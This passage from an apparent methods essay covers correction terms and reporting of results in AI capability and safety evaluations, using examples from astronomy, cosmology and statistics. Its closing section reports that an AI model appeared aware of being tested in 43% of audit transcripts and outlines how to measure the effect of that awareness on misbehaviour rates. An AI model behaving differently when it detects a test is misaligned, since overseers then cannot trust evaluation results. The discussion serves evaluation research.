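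Suppose an evaluator's limit is a 40-hour horizon, the measured horizon is 12 hours, and the next test is four months away. She expects progress to double the horizon by then. If she allows another factor of 1.5 for better elicitation, the projected horizon is 36 hours and the system passes. If she allows a factor of 2, it is 48 hours and the system fails. Unless she has tried stronger elicitation on this system, her test results don't favour one factor over the other.

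## Whether a correction term keeps a conclusion honest or hides a discrepancy

In the last example, an evaluator could have chosen the margin to get the verdict she wanted. But leaving the margin out assumes that she drew out everything the system can do. There are reasonable arguments for and against adding such terms.

### The argument for adding the term

1. A model that leaves out an effect fixes its size at zero.
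2. Zero is often less credible than a range that the analyst could state.
3. So a model with an explicit term for the effect is a more honest account of what she believes.

This is Greenland's defence of bias parameters in epidemiology, and it works equally well for the benchmark score of 70 with an unknown bias.

The first premise holds only if the conclusion goes beyond the test. An evaluator who reports that a system scored 70 on a benchmark needs no assumption about bias, but one who concludes that the system can do 70% of the work the benchmark represents must assume there is none. An evaluator can therefore sometimes avoid a correction by claiming less.

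Whether giving a correction term a range is more credible than assuming it is zero depends on where the range comes from. An epidemiologist can look up smoking rates in a survey, but an evaluator may have only a hunch. The evaluator could also add any number of terms. A developer whose system did badly will more readily think of biases that lowered its score, such as poor prompts, than of biases that raised it. Each term may be reasonable even though together they push the result in one direction.

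Stating a belief honestly also doesn't test it. In the comments under *G.A. Barnard*, Mayo insists that an analyst must be able to call a hypothesis plausible, or even true, and still say it is badly tested.

### The argument that the term protects the model

1. A term that is free enough can absorb any misfit between the model and the data.
2. No misfit then remains that could count against the model.
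3. If no result could have counted against a claim, nobody has tested it.
4. So the term protects the model from the data.

If a correction term added to METR's logistic success curve can take any value at each task length, the corrected curve will fit any pattern of passes, even one in which longer tasks are easier. A good fit is then no evidence that the logistic curve is right.

This objection applies only to terms without effective limits. A reliability ceiling of 0.995 can't explain 12 independent failures in 200 trivial attempts. The limit can also be soft. Smyl describes a method from weather forecasting that penalises the square of each correction, so doubling a correction quadruples the penalty. Large corrections are still possible, but only when the data strongly support them.

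A defender of the term can also reply that its fitted size is evidence of the misfit. In the two-type example, anyone who saw that c was 0.30 would know that a single success rate was badly wrong. This is a good reply if the analyst reports the size, the data determine it, and readers know what size to expect from a correct model. The reply fails for the benchmark with an unknown bias, where the fitted bias only repeats the prior and is 0 ± 5 whatever the system scores.

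The third premise seems right, but a test doesn't always need new data. Mayo says she developed her idea of severity partly to tell ad hoc hypotheses from well-supported ones when both were built to fit known results. Suppose all 12 failures are on one task, and an analyst inspects that task and finds a broken scorer. The failures suggested the explanation, but the analyst probably wouldn't have found a broken scorer if the system's carelessness had caused them.

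### Neptune and Vulcan

Philosophers call a hypothesis ad hoc if its only purpose is to rescue a theory from a contradiction. Karl Popper, in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934), accepted an added hypothesis only if it made the theory more testable. In 1970, Imre Lakatos required an added hypothesis to predict something new, and some of those predictions to eventually come true. He called a research programme "degenerating" if it keeps adding hypotheses without such successes.

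Astronomers twice tried to explain a discrepancy in the 19th century by adding an unseen planet, with opposite results. By the 1840s Uranus was about two arcminutes from its calculated position, or a fifteenth of the width of the full Moon. Urbain Le Verrier kept Newton's law of gravity and added a planet whose mass and orbit he chose to account for the error. On 23 September 1846 Johann Galle searched near Le Verrier's calculated position and found Neptune within one degree of it. A random guess along the zodiac would have come that close only about once in 180 tries, even if an undiscovered planet had been certain to lie there.

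Le Verrier's other figures were poor. He made the planet about twice as massive as Neptune and put it 36 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, instead of 30. A heavy planet far away pulls on Uranus about as hard as a lighter one nearby, so mass and distance were hard to estimate separately from the data. William Lassell discovered a moon of Neptune that October, and astronomers used its orbit to measure the planet's mass independently.

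In 1859 Le Verrier reported a similar problem with Mercury. The point of its orbit closest to the Sun was advancing by 38 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory predicted (the modern figure is 43). He again proposed unseen matter, this time between Mercury and the Sun. A country doctor then reported seeing a small planet cross the Sun's face, which became known as Vulcan. Le Verrier calculated that it had only a seventeenth of Mercury's mass, far too little to explain the advance. He predicted another crossing in March 1877, but astronomers looked for it and saw nothing. Searches during eclipses had also found nothing convincing by 1908. Meanwhile the hypothesis had changed from a planet to a group of smaller bodies and then to a cloud of dust, which was harder to rule out.

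In 1894 Asaph Hall tried a different correction, changing the exponent in Newton's inverse-square law from 2 to 2.00000016 to match Mercury's motion. But the new law would also have made the Moon's orbit turn by about 140 extra arcseconds a century, which Ernest Brown's calculations of the Moon's motion ruled out in 1903. In 1915 Einstein derived all 43 arcseconds per century of Mercury's unexplained precession from general relativity, without adjusting any parameter.

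The Vulcan hypothesis satisfied Popper's rule at first, because astronomers could use it to work out where and when to look. Le Verrier couldn't have known in advance that Neptune existed and Vulcan didn't, and astronomers found out only by looking. Paul Feyerabend objected that Lakatos's standard sets no limit on how long to wait before giving up, and in Mercury's case the wait lasted over half a century. An evaluator can set a deadline, such as the next release of the model or the day when new human labels arrive.

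### A parameter added to expose a discrepancy

In cosmology, researchers have used a correction term to make a discrepancy visible. The cosmic microwave background is light from the early universe, and the gravity of matter along its path bends it slightly, an effect called lensing. Lensing smooths the peaks in a graph of how strongly the light's temperature varies at different angular scales. The standard cosmological model predicts how much smoothing there should be.

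Calabrese, Slosar and colleagues (2008), in *Cosmic Microwave Weak lensing data as a test for the dark universe*, multiplied the predicted strength of the lensing by a new parameter:

lensing in the fit = A_L × lensing predicted by the model

The correction term was introduced as a "fudge scaling parameter". A value of 0 means no lensing, and 1 means as much lensing as the model predicts.

Calabrese and colleagues let A_L vary because an experiment called ACBAR had reported lensing at more than three standard errors, when its sensitivity should have allowed only about one. Data from ACBAR and the WMAP satellite together gave A_L a value of 3.1, with a 95% interval of 1.6 to 4.9. The detection was so strong because the data were smoother than the model predicted. Calabrese and colleagues considered chance, new physics and a fault in the experiment as explanations, and expected the Planck satellite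 to test the result.

*Planck 2018 results. VI. Cosmological parameters* (2018) reports a much smaller excess, with A_L at 1.180 ± 0.065, or 2.8 standard errors above 1. Even here, the fitted A_L does not directly measure the misfit. The data fit best with only about 10% more lensing than the standard model predicts, but freeing A_L also moved the fit to a lower matter density. That lower density predicts less lensing, and a value of A_L near 1.2 made up the difference.

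Planck also measured lensing more directly, from the distortions in its maps, and this amplitude was 1.011 ± 0.028 of the predicted one. *Planck 2018 results. V. CMB power spectra and likelihoods* (2019) cautions that A_L is not a physical parameter and may simply be fitting a statistical fluctuation. The estimate also depends on how researchers process the data. Addison, Bennett and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the $A_L$ Lensing Anomaly in Planck 2018 Temperature Data*, collect these published values:

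| Planck data | Analysis | A_L | Standard errors above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 release | Plik | 1.180 ± 0.065 | 2.8 |
| 2018 release | CamSpec | 1.146 ± 0.061 | 2.4 |
| Reprocessed | CamSpec | 1.095 ± 0.056 | 1.7 |
| Reprocessed | HiLLiPoP | 1.036 ± 0.051 | 0.7 |

Addison and colleagues traced part of the excess in Planck's 2018 temperature data to the 217 GHz frequency. When they masked more of the dust in our galaxy, the estimate from that frequency shifted by more than chance could explain. Without that frequency, an excess of 1.8 standard errors remained, so they concluded that the excess had no single simple cause. They treat A_L as a proxy for whatever is producing the pattern, not as evidence of extra lensing.

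Data from other telescopes support the same conclusion. *The Atacama Cosmology Telescope* (2025) reports no excess lensing and no sign of the residual pattern that had raised A_L in the 2018 Planck data. *SPT-3G D1* (2025) combines data from the Atacama and South Pole telescopes and reports an A_L of 1.011, with an error of about 0.05. According to *The CosmoVerse White Paper* (2025), such results support the view that the anomaly came from errors in the 2018 Planck data.

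The question isn't fully settled. *Cosmological Concordance in an Especially Opaque Universe* (2026) cites a value of 1.043 ± 0.049 for WMAP and the Atacama telescope, but also an excess of about two standard errors in one data combination that uses reprocessed Planck data. *A short blanket for cosmology* (2025) uses separate parameters for the smoothing and for the directly measured lensing. It finds an excess in the direct measurement, and adding data from a galaxy survey increases that excess.

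A term with a physical meaning could have absorbed the same misfit less visibly. Addison and colleagues point out that if the analyst lets space be curved instead, the 2018 data favour a closed universe at about three standard errors. That fit gives an expansion rate of 54 km/s/Mpc, while an estimate without Planck gives 68. Similarly, *Constraints on the normal branch of DGP gravity from SPT galaxy clusters* (2025) describes an apparent sign of modified gravity in the 2018 Planck data that disappears if the analyst lets A_L vary or uses the reprocessed data.

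A_L was useful because the standard model predicts its value and researchers could compare it with a direct measurement. Addison and colleagues recommend letting it vary as a check on other conclusions drawn from the 2018 data. A conclusion that still holds when A_L varies probably doesn't depend on the anomaly, whatever caused it.

### When an extra parameter makes predictions worse

Adding A_L improved the fit to Planck's 2018 data by 9.7 units of chi-square, which is 4.85 units of log-likelihood. Some improvement is inevitable, because any free parameter can fit part of the noise. Forster and Sober (1994), in *How to Tell When Simpler, More Unified, or Less Ad Hoc Theories Will Provide More Accurate Predictions*, introduced philosophers to a formula by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike that allows for this:

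estimated predictive accuracy = log-likelihood of the best fit − k

Here k is the number of adjustable parameters. In large samples, adding a useless parameter raises the log-likelihood of the data used in the fit by 0.5 on average, and lowers that of an equally large new dataset by 0.5. The fit therefore overstates the parameter's effect on the log-likelihood of new data by 1 on average. Forster and Sober used this result to explain why theories with many ad hoc additions tend to predict badly.

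A correction for a real effect can also make predictions worse. Suppose a benchmark inflates scores by 1 point, and an evaluator can estimate the inflation only with a standard error of 3. If she makes no correction, her squared error is 1. If she subtracts her estimate, the expected squared error is 9. An unrestricted correction improves accuracy only if the effect is larger than the standard error of its estimate.

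Using a prior reduces the error. If effects of this kind vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1, the best estimate is a tenth of the raw one, and the expected squared error falls to 0.9. This is slightly better than making no correction, but the improvement depends on having the right prior.

Judged by Akaike's formula alone, A_L was worth keeping, since the improvement in fit, 4.85, is well above the penalty of 1. Yet the estimate of A_L, 1.18, is more than three standard errors above the combined result from the Atacama and South Pole telescopes. The formula estimates accuracy on new data from the same source, so it can't detect a fault in the instrument or the processing.

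A cosmologist could also avoid the penalty by fitting A_L and then declaring 1.18 a constant of nature, as Hall in effect did with his exponent. The model would then fit just as well with no extra adjustable parameter. *Simplicity and the sub family problem for model selection* replies that weighing fit against simplicity works only for models that someone had a reason to consider independently of the current data. John Norton, in *Model Selection*, denies that a universal principle of parsimony exists and argues that appeals to simplicity stand in for background facts. For a correction term, the most important background fact is whether the effect exists.

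### Right on average, wrong about growth

A correction can have a real cause and the right average size and still support a false conclusion. Suppose the questions in a benchmark gradually leak into the training data over five generations of a model:

| Generation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Growth per generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported score | 60 | 64 | 68 | 72 | 76 | 4 |
| True inflation | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 2 |
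| True score | 58 | 60 | 62 | 64 | 66 | 2 |
| Reported score minus 6 | 54 | 58 | 62 | 66 | 70 | 4 |

The average inflation is 6 points, so subtracting 6 from every score gives the right average, 62. But the differences between generations don't change, so the corrected scores still grow by 4 points a generation, twice the true rate. They are 4 points too low for the first generation and 4 points too high for the last.

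An evaluator could not detect the problem from the residuals, because the scores lie exactly on a straight line before and after the correction. If she also tested the third generation on new questions, she would find an inflation of exactly 6 and could easily take this as confirmation.

Admitting that the constant is uncertain doesn't help either, because a shared error cancels when she calculates growth. The table shows how her assumptions about inflation affect the growth estimate, but it leaves out sampling error in the reported scores.

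| Treatment of inflation | 95% interval for growth |
|---|---|
| The same in every generation, size unknown | Exactly 4 |
| Independent in each generation, standard deviation 3 | 2.1 to 5.9 |
| Steady drift of unknown direction, standard deviation 2 per generation | 0.1 to 7.9 |
| Measured in generations 1 and 5, standard error 1 each | 1.3 to 2.7 |

The reported scores determine only the sum of the growth in ability and the growth in inflation. An interval that allows for drift reflects this uncertainty but is very wide. Only the measurements at both ends show that ability grew by about 2.

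### Conditions for an honest term

An analyst who adds a term should be able to name the cause it represents. Astronomers who proposed a planet knew where to look for it, but a term for "unknown influences" makes no prediction about anything else. Naming the cause before the fit also gives the analyst an independent reason to consider the model, which stops her from relabelling a fitted number as a constant. A purely diagnostic term like A_L doesn't need a named cause, because its purpose is to show that something is wrong, but it does need one once someone uses it to correct a result.

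She should also limit the term's size before seeing the misfit. This answers the objection that the term could absorb anything. The limit can be a fixed range, a prior or a penalty, but it has to be tight enough that some results would count against the model. If the estimate ends up at the limit, as two parameters in the heart-cell model did, she should suspect that the term is absorbing something else.

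The size of the term should come from independent data if possible. Otherwise the same results are used to estimate both the term and the parameter of interest, and a change in one can offset a change in the other. Lei and colleagues suggest treating validation as a way to estimate a model's discrepancy rather than to confirm the model. The independent data must also cover the same scope as the conclusion. A measurement of inflation in one generation can correct that generation's score, but correcting a trend takes measurements from at least two generations. Evidence that the effect is real is stronger if several sources give the same size for it, which they did not for A_L.

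The corrected model should make a prediction that could fail, and the test should come soon enough to matter. In the benchmark example, the constant correction predicts that the fifth generation will score 70 on new questions of the same difficulty, but it would score about 66.

Finally, readers need to see the result without the correction term so they can judge how much of the conclusion depends on it. Anyone who disputes the stated cause of the discrepancy can then still use the uncorrected result.

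### How the AI corrections compare

METR, Luo and colleagues, and Fiedler published results with and without the corrections they tested, so the table covers only the other four conditions. The last row is for the safety margin discussed at the end of the previous section.

| Correction | Named cause | Limit set in advance | Independent data | Test it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability ceiling | Careless failures | Fixed at 0.995 | Rates of human slips | More trivial tasks |
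| SIMEX | Noise in human times | Noise level estimated first | Repeated timings of some tasks | New timings |
| Answer effects | Preference for certain answers | Weak penalty only | None | Reversed questions |
| Shared judge calibration | Judge's errors | Error rates fixed | Labels for another model | Labels for the new model |
| Elicitation margin | Ability the test missed | Evaluator's choice | Gains on other systems | Stronger elicitation |

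The reliability ceiling is an honest correction, but it is probably too weak. Evaluators who measure the slip rate on trivial tasks, instead of borrowing a human rate, should choose tasks that don't also help determine the horizon.

SIMEX corrects for an error with a well-documented cause and uses a reasonable estimate of the noise. Its main weakness is that it leaves out the error in the opposite direction that comes from METR discarding failed human attempts, so a correction term can meet these conditions and still make the time horizon less accurate.

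Answer effects are more convincing as a diagnosis than as a correction. Like A_L, they have a natural expected value, in their case zero, and the contrast between "Yes" and "No" questions is clearly not zero. But the corrected ranking depends on a convention that no benchmark result can contradict.

Shared calibration appears to meet most of the conditions. The cause is real, human labels constrain the error rates, and the labels are independent of the new model's score. But in Fiedler's biology comparison, the labels came from only one of the two models. This is the same mistake as measuring inflation in one generation and using it to correct a trend.

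The elicitation margin is the correction term most like Vulcan. If an evaluator tries stronger elicitation and finds no hidden ability, she can always say that a better technique would have found it. A safety margin may still be sensible, since missing a dangerous capability can do far more harm than delaying a harmless system. But she should decide in advance which techniques to try and how much to shrink the margin if they find nothing.

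## Reporting a result that depends on the model

An evaluator can publish a result with and without one correction, but usually several choices are open at once, and the conclusion holds under only some of them. Suppose a company will release the model only if fewer than 10% of its answers are harmful, and the judge flagged 20% of 10,000 answers as harmful. Correcting for a sensitivity and specificity of 0.90 gives a rate of 12.5%, so the model fails. If the judge's specificity on this model is really 0.85, the corrected rate is 6.7% and the model passes. Researchers in several fields have methods for reporting results like this, but not all of those methods work for AI evaluations.

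### Running every reasonable analysis

A multiverse analysis repeats one test on every version of the data that a researcher could reasonably have prepared. *Increasing Transparency* (Steegen et al., 2016) demonstrated this on a study of 275 women. The original researchers had reported that fertility was linked to religiosity in opposite directions for single women and women in relationships (p = 0.012). Steegen et al. listed five ways to define the fertile days, two ways to predict a woman's next period, three ways to decide who counted as single, and several rules for excluding participants. After they dropped inconsistent combinations, 120 datasets remained. Only seven gave a p-value below 0.05, close to the six that would be expected on average if there were no effect.

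Specification-curve analysis adds a formal test. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2020), in *Specification curve analysis*, list the justified analyses, plot all the results in order of size, and test them jointly. According to software documentation on R-universe, the test compares the plotted curve with curves from resampled data in which the true effect is zero. Of the three published findings that Simonsohn and colleagues checked, one was robust, one was weak and one was not robust at all. The test shows whether there is any effect, but not which analysis measured it correctly.

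The results of both methods depend on which analyses are included. Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman, in *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, describe a dispute in which two teams ran specification curves on the same three datasets about teenagers and digital technology. One team concluded that any link with well-being was small. The other disagreed with some of the first team's choices and found a substantial negative link between social media use and girls' well-being. An analyst can also leave out inconvenient analyses, so *Crowdsourcing multiverse analyses* proposes letting other researchers help choose which analyses to run.

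Rohrer and colleagues warn that the analyses on a list may estimate different quantities. In the judge example, 20% is the share of answers the judge flagged, while 12.5% and 6.7% are estimates of the share that are harmful. A range of "6.7% to 20%" would mix uncertainty about the harmful share with the difference between the flagged share and the harmful share.

### Why a range over models is not a confidence interval

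The 95% in a 95% confidence interval refers to repeated random sampling. Analysts don't draw their analyses at random from a population, so the share of analyses that give a certain result is not a probability. Adding ten slight variants of one analysis would make its result look more common without adding any evidence. Rohrer and colleagues cite the term "illusion of probability" for the mistake of treating this share as a probability.

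The range also leaves out sampling error. Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 across reasonable curves, while its confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. And if all the analyses share a mistake, such as overestimates of how long tasks take humans, their results can be close together but wrong.

An analyst can calculate a 95% interval under each model and report a combined interval from the lowest limit to the highest. If at least one of the models is right, the combined interval covers the truth in at least 95% of repeated samples. This coverage is no longer guaranteed if all the models are wrong, and one badly fitting model can make the interval too wide to be useful.

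### How large the omission would have to be

A sensitivity analysis can estimate how large an omitted effect must be to reverse the conclusion, instead of listing alternatives. Jerome Cornfield and colleagues used this approach in 1959 for smoking and lung cancer. Smokers had about nine times the risk of non-smokers. For a hidden trait to explain all of that increase, it would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers, and nobody knew of such a trait.

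The same reasoning applies to the workers exposed to a chemical, who had 1.5 times the usual risk of a disease. If 60% of them smoke and 40% of other people do, smoking can't explain the whole excess no matter how dangerous it is, because 60% is only 1.5 times 40%. If smoking triples the risk, the two smoking rates would have to be about 70% and 30% to explain it.

For the judge, the analyst sets the corrected rate to 10% and solves for the specificity:

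(0.20 + Sp − 1) / (0.90 + Sp − 1) = 0.10, so Sp = 0.878

The model fails if the judge clears more than 87.8% of its harmless answers and passes if the judge clears less. Changing the judge's sensitivity from 80% to 100% moves this threshold only from 86.7% to 88.9%.

Judging how likely the tipping point is takes evidence from outside the calculation. Suppose the figure of 0.90 comes from 175 harmless answers that people labelled. Its standard error is then 0.023, so 0.878 is only about one standard error away, even if the judge behaves the same way on both models. A tipping point for one omission can also be falsely reassuring when there are several, because two effects that are each too small to reverse a conclusion may reverse it together.

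### Averaging models and stacking them

Bayesian model averaging combines the predictions of several models:

prediction = Σ p(M | data) × prediction of M

The weight p(M | data) is the posterior probability that model M is the true one. Weighting models this way works well if the true model is among the candidates and the priors are right. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues point out in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (2017) that the weights are very sensitive to priors that hardly affect the estimates. If a parameter is probably between −1 and 1, widening its prior from a scale of 10 to a scale of 100 changes its estimate very little but cuts the model's weight roughly tenfold.

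Stacking chooses weights to predict well, without asking which model is true. Each model predicts every observation from the others, and the analyst picks non-negative weights w that add up to 1 and maximise

Σ log(Σ w × probability the model gave to the left-out observation)

The outer sum runs over observations and the inner one over models.

Model averaging and stacking differ sharply when every candidate model is wrong. Suppose one model of the two-type data assigns every attempt a success probability of 0.5, and another assigns 0.9. After 6,000 successes in 10,000 attempts, the first model's log-likelihood is 2,911 higher, so model averaging gives it practically all the weight and predicts 50%. Stacking gives the first model a weight of 0.75 and the second 0.25, which predicts 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 60%. Both predictions are wrong for work with only 10% type A tasks, where the true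 success rate is 36%.

Duplicate models are another problem for model averaging. Yao and colleagues simulated data from a bell curve centred on 3.4 and used eight candidate models, centred on the whole numbers from 1 to 8. After 15 observations that average exactly 3.4, model averaging favours the candidate at 3 over the one at 4 by about 4.5 to 1. If the analyst lists the candidate at 4 five times, with the same prior weight for each copy, the copies together outweigh the candidate at 3. In the simulations, adding copies made the averaged predictions worse but didn't change the stacked predictions, apart from numerical noise.

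Stacking can be unstable in small samples, and it optimises only for new data that resemble the existing data. Its weights are not probabilities that the models are true. *A Bayes interpretation of stacking for M-complete and M-open settings* (2016) gives stacking a Bayesian justification for cases where the analyst can specify a true model outside the list, but not when nobody can specify one.

Neither method can settle the release decision. A specificity of 0.90 with 12.5% harmful answers and a specificity of 0.85 with 6.7% both predict exactly 2,000 flags, so the flag count doesn't determine how much weight to give each. Averaging the two harm rates with equal weights gives 9.6%, which passes, but putting 60% of the weight on the first gives 10.2%, which fails. The weights come from the evaluator's prior, so if she published either average, the pass or fail result would depend on that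 prior.

### Giving the data less weight

A tempered likelihood makes a Bayesian analysis learn more slowly from the data:

posterior ∝ prior × likelihood^η

With η = 1 this is ordinary Bayes, and with η = 0 the data have no effect. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) shows why someone might want η below 1. In one simulation, the true relation was a flat line. About half of the 100 data points lay exactly on it at a single spot, and the rest were scattered around it. The candidate models were polynomials that assumed equal noise everywhere. They included the flat line, which was the best available approximation, but the ordinary posterior gave more weight to wiggly curves that predicted badly.

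Averaging over many complex curves can give better probabilities for the data than any one model on the list, so the posterior gives more weight to complex models even though the average curve is worse. In Grünwald and van Ommen's main experiments, ordinary Bayes recovered only at very large sample sizes, and it needed even more data when they added more complex models. They infer that it would never recover with an unlimited number of such models, but they base this on simulations rather than a proof.

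Their repair, SafeBayes, tries many values of η and keeps the one with the lowest total loss. For each value, it goes through the data in order, predicts each observation from the earlier ones, and scores the individual models in the posterior rather than their pooled prediction. In the flat-line example, it chose an η of about 0.4 and predicted well. When the model was correct, it was usually slightly worse than ordinary Bayes. Choosing η by a standard Bayesian method failed, and the usual model selection criteria, including cross-validation, also had serious trouble with these data.

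In the supplementary material to the 2017 version, Grünwald and van Ommen acknowledge that the chosen η depends on the order of the data, that their proof that the method works holds only under restrictive conditions, and that the meaning of its intervals is an open question. They also suggest using the method as a diagnostic, since an η far from 1 means the model can't be right as it stands.

Tempering can't correct an estimate of the wrong quantity. In the two-type example, setting η = 0.5 would count the 10,000 attempts as 5,000 and give an interval of about 0.59 to 0.61. For the interval to include the deployment rate of 0.36, η would have to be about 0.0016, which is equivalent to having 16 attempts. An analyst who had only the test data would have no reason to choose that value.

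### Profiling over the choice of curve

Physicists looking for the Higgs boson had to find a small bump of signal on a large, smooth background, and they had no theory to determine which curve the background followed. A common approach was to try several curves and report the spread of the results. Dauncey, Kenzie and colleagues (2014) call this approach somewhat arbitrary in *Handling uncertainties in background shapes*. Their method, discrete profiling, treats the choice of curve as one more unknown parameter.

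For each possible size of the signal, the analyst fits every candidate curve and keeps the best value of Λ, which is minus twice the log-likelihood up to a constant. The resulting profile has a minimum at the best estimate. The 68% interval contains every signal size whose Λ is within 1 of the minimum, and the 95% interval uses 4. Dauncey and colleagues tested this on simulated data with a true signal of 1:

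| Background curve | Estimated signal | 68% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Power law | 0.93 | 0.43 to 1.40 |
| Exponential | 0.72 | 0.27 to 1.24 |
| Straight line | 0.01 | −0.46 to 0.52 |
| All curves, discrete profiling | 0.93 | 0.37 to 1.40 |

A fourth curve gave the same result as the power law. Taking the lowest and highest limits would give a range of −0.46 to 1.40. In discrete profiling, the straight line has no effect on the result because it fits badly, and the exponential affects it only for small signals, where it fits best. Adding duplicate curves does not change the result.

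Curves with more parameters always fit at least as well as curves with fewer, so the method adds a penalty c to Λ for each parameter. With no penalty, a six-parameter polynomial determined the whole profile, whereas with Akaike's penalty of 2, no curve with more than two parameters influenced it. The Higgs analysis used a penalty of 1, a choice that Dauncey and colleagues say has no absolute justification.

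In simulations with simple backgrounds, fitting a single wrong curve biased the estimate by up to half its standard error, while profiling kept the bias to about a tenth. Intervals from profiling covered the truth about as often as they should. The bias was larger when the true background was a five- or six-parameter polynomial, because few candidate curves could match it. *Gaussian Process Eigenmodes for Statistical and Systematic Uncertainties in Template Fits* (2026) contrasts profiling with fitting a smooth background first and then fixing it, which doesn't let the background adjust while the analyst estimates the signal.

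Evaluators could use the same method to choose among success curves, but it is less useful for the judge because both specificities fit the flags perfectly. If each is treated as exact, profiling gives two separate 95% intervals, 5.6% to 7.7% and 11.5% to 13.5%. They are separate only because nobody listed a specificity between 0.85 and 0.90. Including the values in between gives a single interval of 5.6% to 13.5%, which contains the limit.

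### What preregistration adds

An analyst who preregisters writes down her analysis, and ideally her decision rule, before she sees the results. Readers then know she didn't choose the specificity to get the verdict she wanted. Rohrer and colleagues note that without a registered plan, researchers may decide which analyses are equivalent by looking at which ones support their result.

Registering a model doesn't make it right. The one-rate model would still have missed the deployment rate if an evaluator had registered it. Canale's preregistered verdict that scaling helps with false answers depended on his target of 10%. Because he registered that target, we know he didn't pick it to suit the result, but it could still be the wrong target.

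If an analyst finds a fault in her plan before the outcomes are known, she can register a second plan and keep the first on record, as OpenAI's researchers did with their forecasts for GPT-5.4. If she finds it after seeing the results, it is too late to do this, so she should report both the planned analysis and the revised one.

### A report on the release decision

For the judge, the evaluator's table of analyses is short:

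| Analysis | Assumed sensitivity | Assumed specificity | Harmful answers | 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 1 | 1 | 20% | Fails |
| Corrected | 0.90 | 0.90 | 12.5% | Fails |
| Corrected, lower specificity | 0.90 | 0.85 | 6.7% | Passes |

Suppose the error rates come from people's labels for 175 harmless and 25 harmful answers by an earlier model. The report could read:

> The judge flagged 2,000 of the new model's 10,000 answers. If the judge makes mistakes as often on this model as on the earlier one, 12.5% of the answers are harmful (95% interval 7.2% to 17.8%). If it clears 85% of the new model's harmless answers instead of 90%, the figure is 6.7%. The estimate equals the 10% limit when this rate is 87.8%. Nobody has measured the rate on the new model, so these results do not show whether the model meets the limit. Before the release decision, people will label 200 flagged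 and 200 unflagged answers from the new model, chosen at random. The company will release the model only if the new 95% interval lies entirely below 10%.

The two analyses predict different labels. If the specificity is 0.90, about 112 of the 200 flagged answers will be harmful, and if it is 0.85, about 60 will be. The evaluator also needs the unflagged answers, because a judge that misses more than expected would leave harmful answers there. The new estimate is

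0.2 × harmful share of flagged + 0.8 × harmful share of unflagged

The interval uses no assumption about the judge's error rates. It would be roughly 10.6% to 14.4% in the first case and 5.0% to 8.3% in the second, so 400 labels would probably be enough to decide in either case. If the true rate is close to 10%, 400 labels won't be enough, and under the registered rule the company would not release the model.

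### What AI evaluators have published

METR's March 2026 study of time horizons is close to a multiverse analysis. It lists the main sources of uncertainty in a table with the size of each effect, and identifies noise in task lengths as the one its author is least sure about. It also reports small effects. Dropping either the weights for task families or the shortest tasks changes horizons by less than 10%.

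METR reports that most of the variations it tried lowered the 50% horizons of recent systems. This is partly because of which variations were practical to try. METR lists four other changes as reasonable but too large for the study, and one of them, accounting for people who failed a task, would probably raise horizons. Readers who judged by how many variations lowered or raised horizons would therefore underestimate the horizons.

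The study's figures are enough for a sensitivity analysis, although it doesn't test a decision itself. Suppose the claim is that Claude Opus 4.6's horizon is longer than an eight-hour working day. A cut of 33% would bring the published 12 hours down to eight. METR's noise correction cuts it by 36%, and using only private tasks cuts it by 40%. Either change puts the estimate below eight hours and reverses the claim, although both results are well inside the published confidence interval.

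METR said in its June report on GPT-5.6 Sol that the result depended mainly on how it scored runs in which the model cheated. OpenAI went further in one respect by registering its deployment forecasts and later publishing how far off they were.

System cards have been less complete on evaluation awareness. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic published two explanations that imply different rates of misuse in deployment. For Claude Mythos 5.2, it reported that awareness appeared to affect 43% of audit transcripts, but according to a critic, it did not estimate the effect.

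Readers would learn more from a tipping point than from the 43% alone. Suppose the audit finds misbehaviour in 2% of all transcripts, none of it among the 43%, and the limit is 5%. If awareness made no difference in the other transcripts, the model would exceed the limit only if, without awareness, it would have misbehaved in more than 7% (3 / 43) of the affected transcripts. A developer could then remove the cues that reveal a test, rerun those scenarios, and check whether the misbehaviour rate is above 7%.
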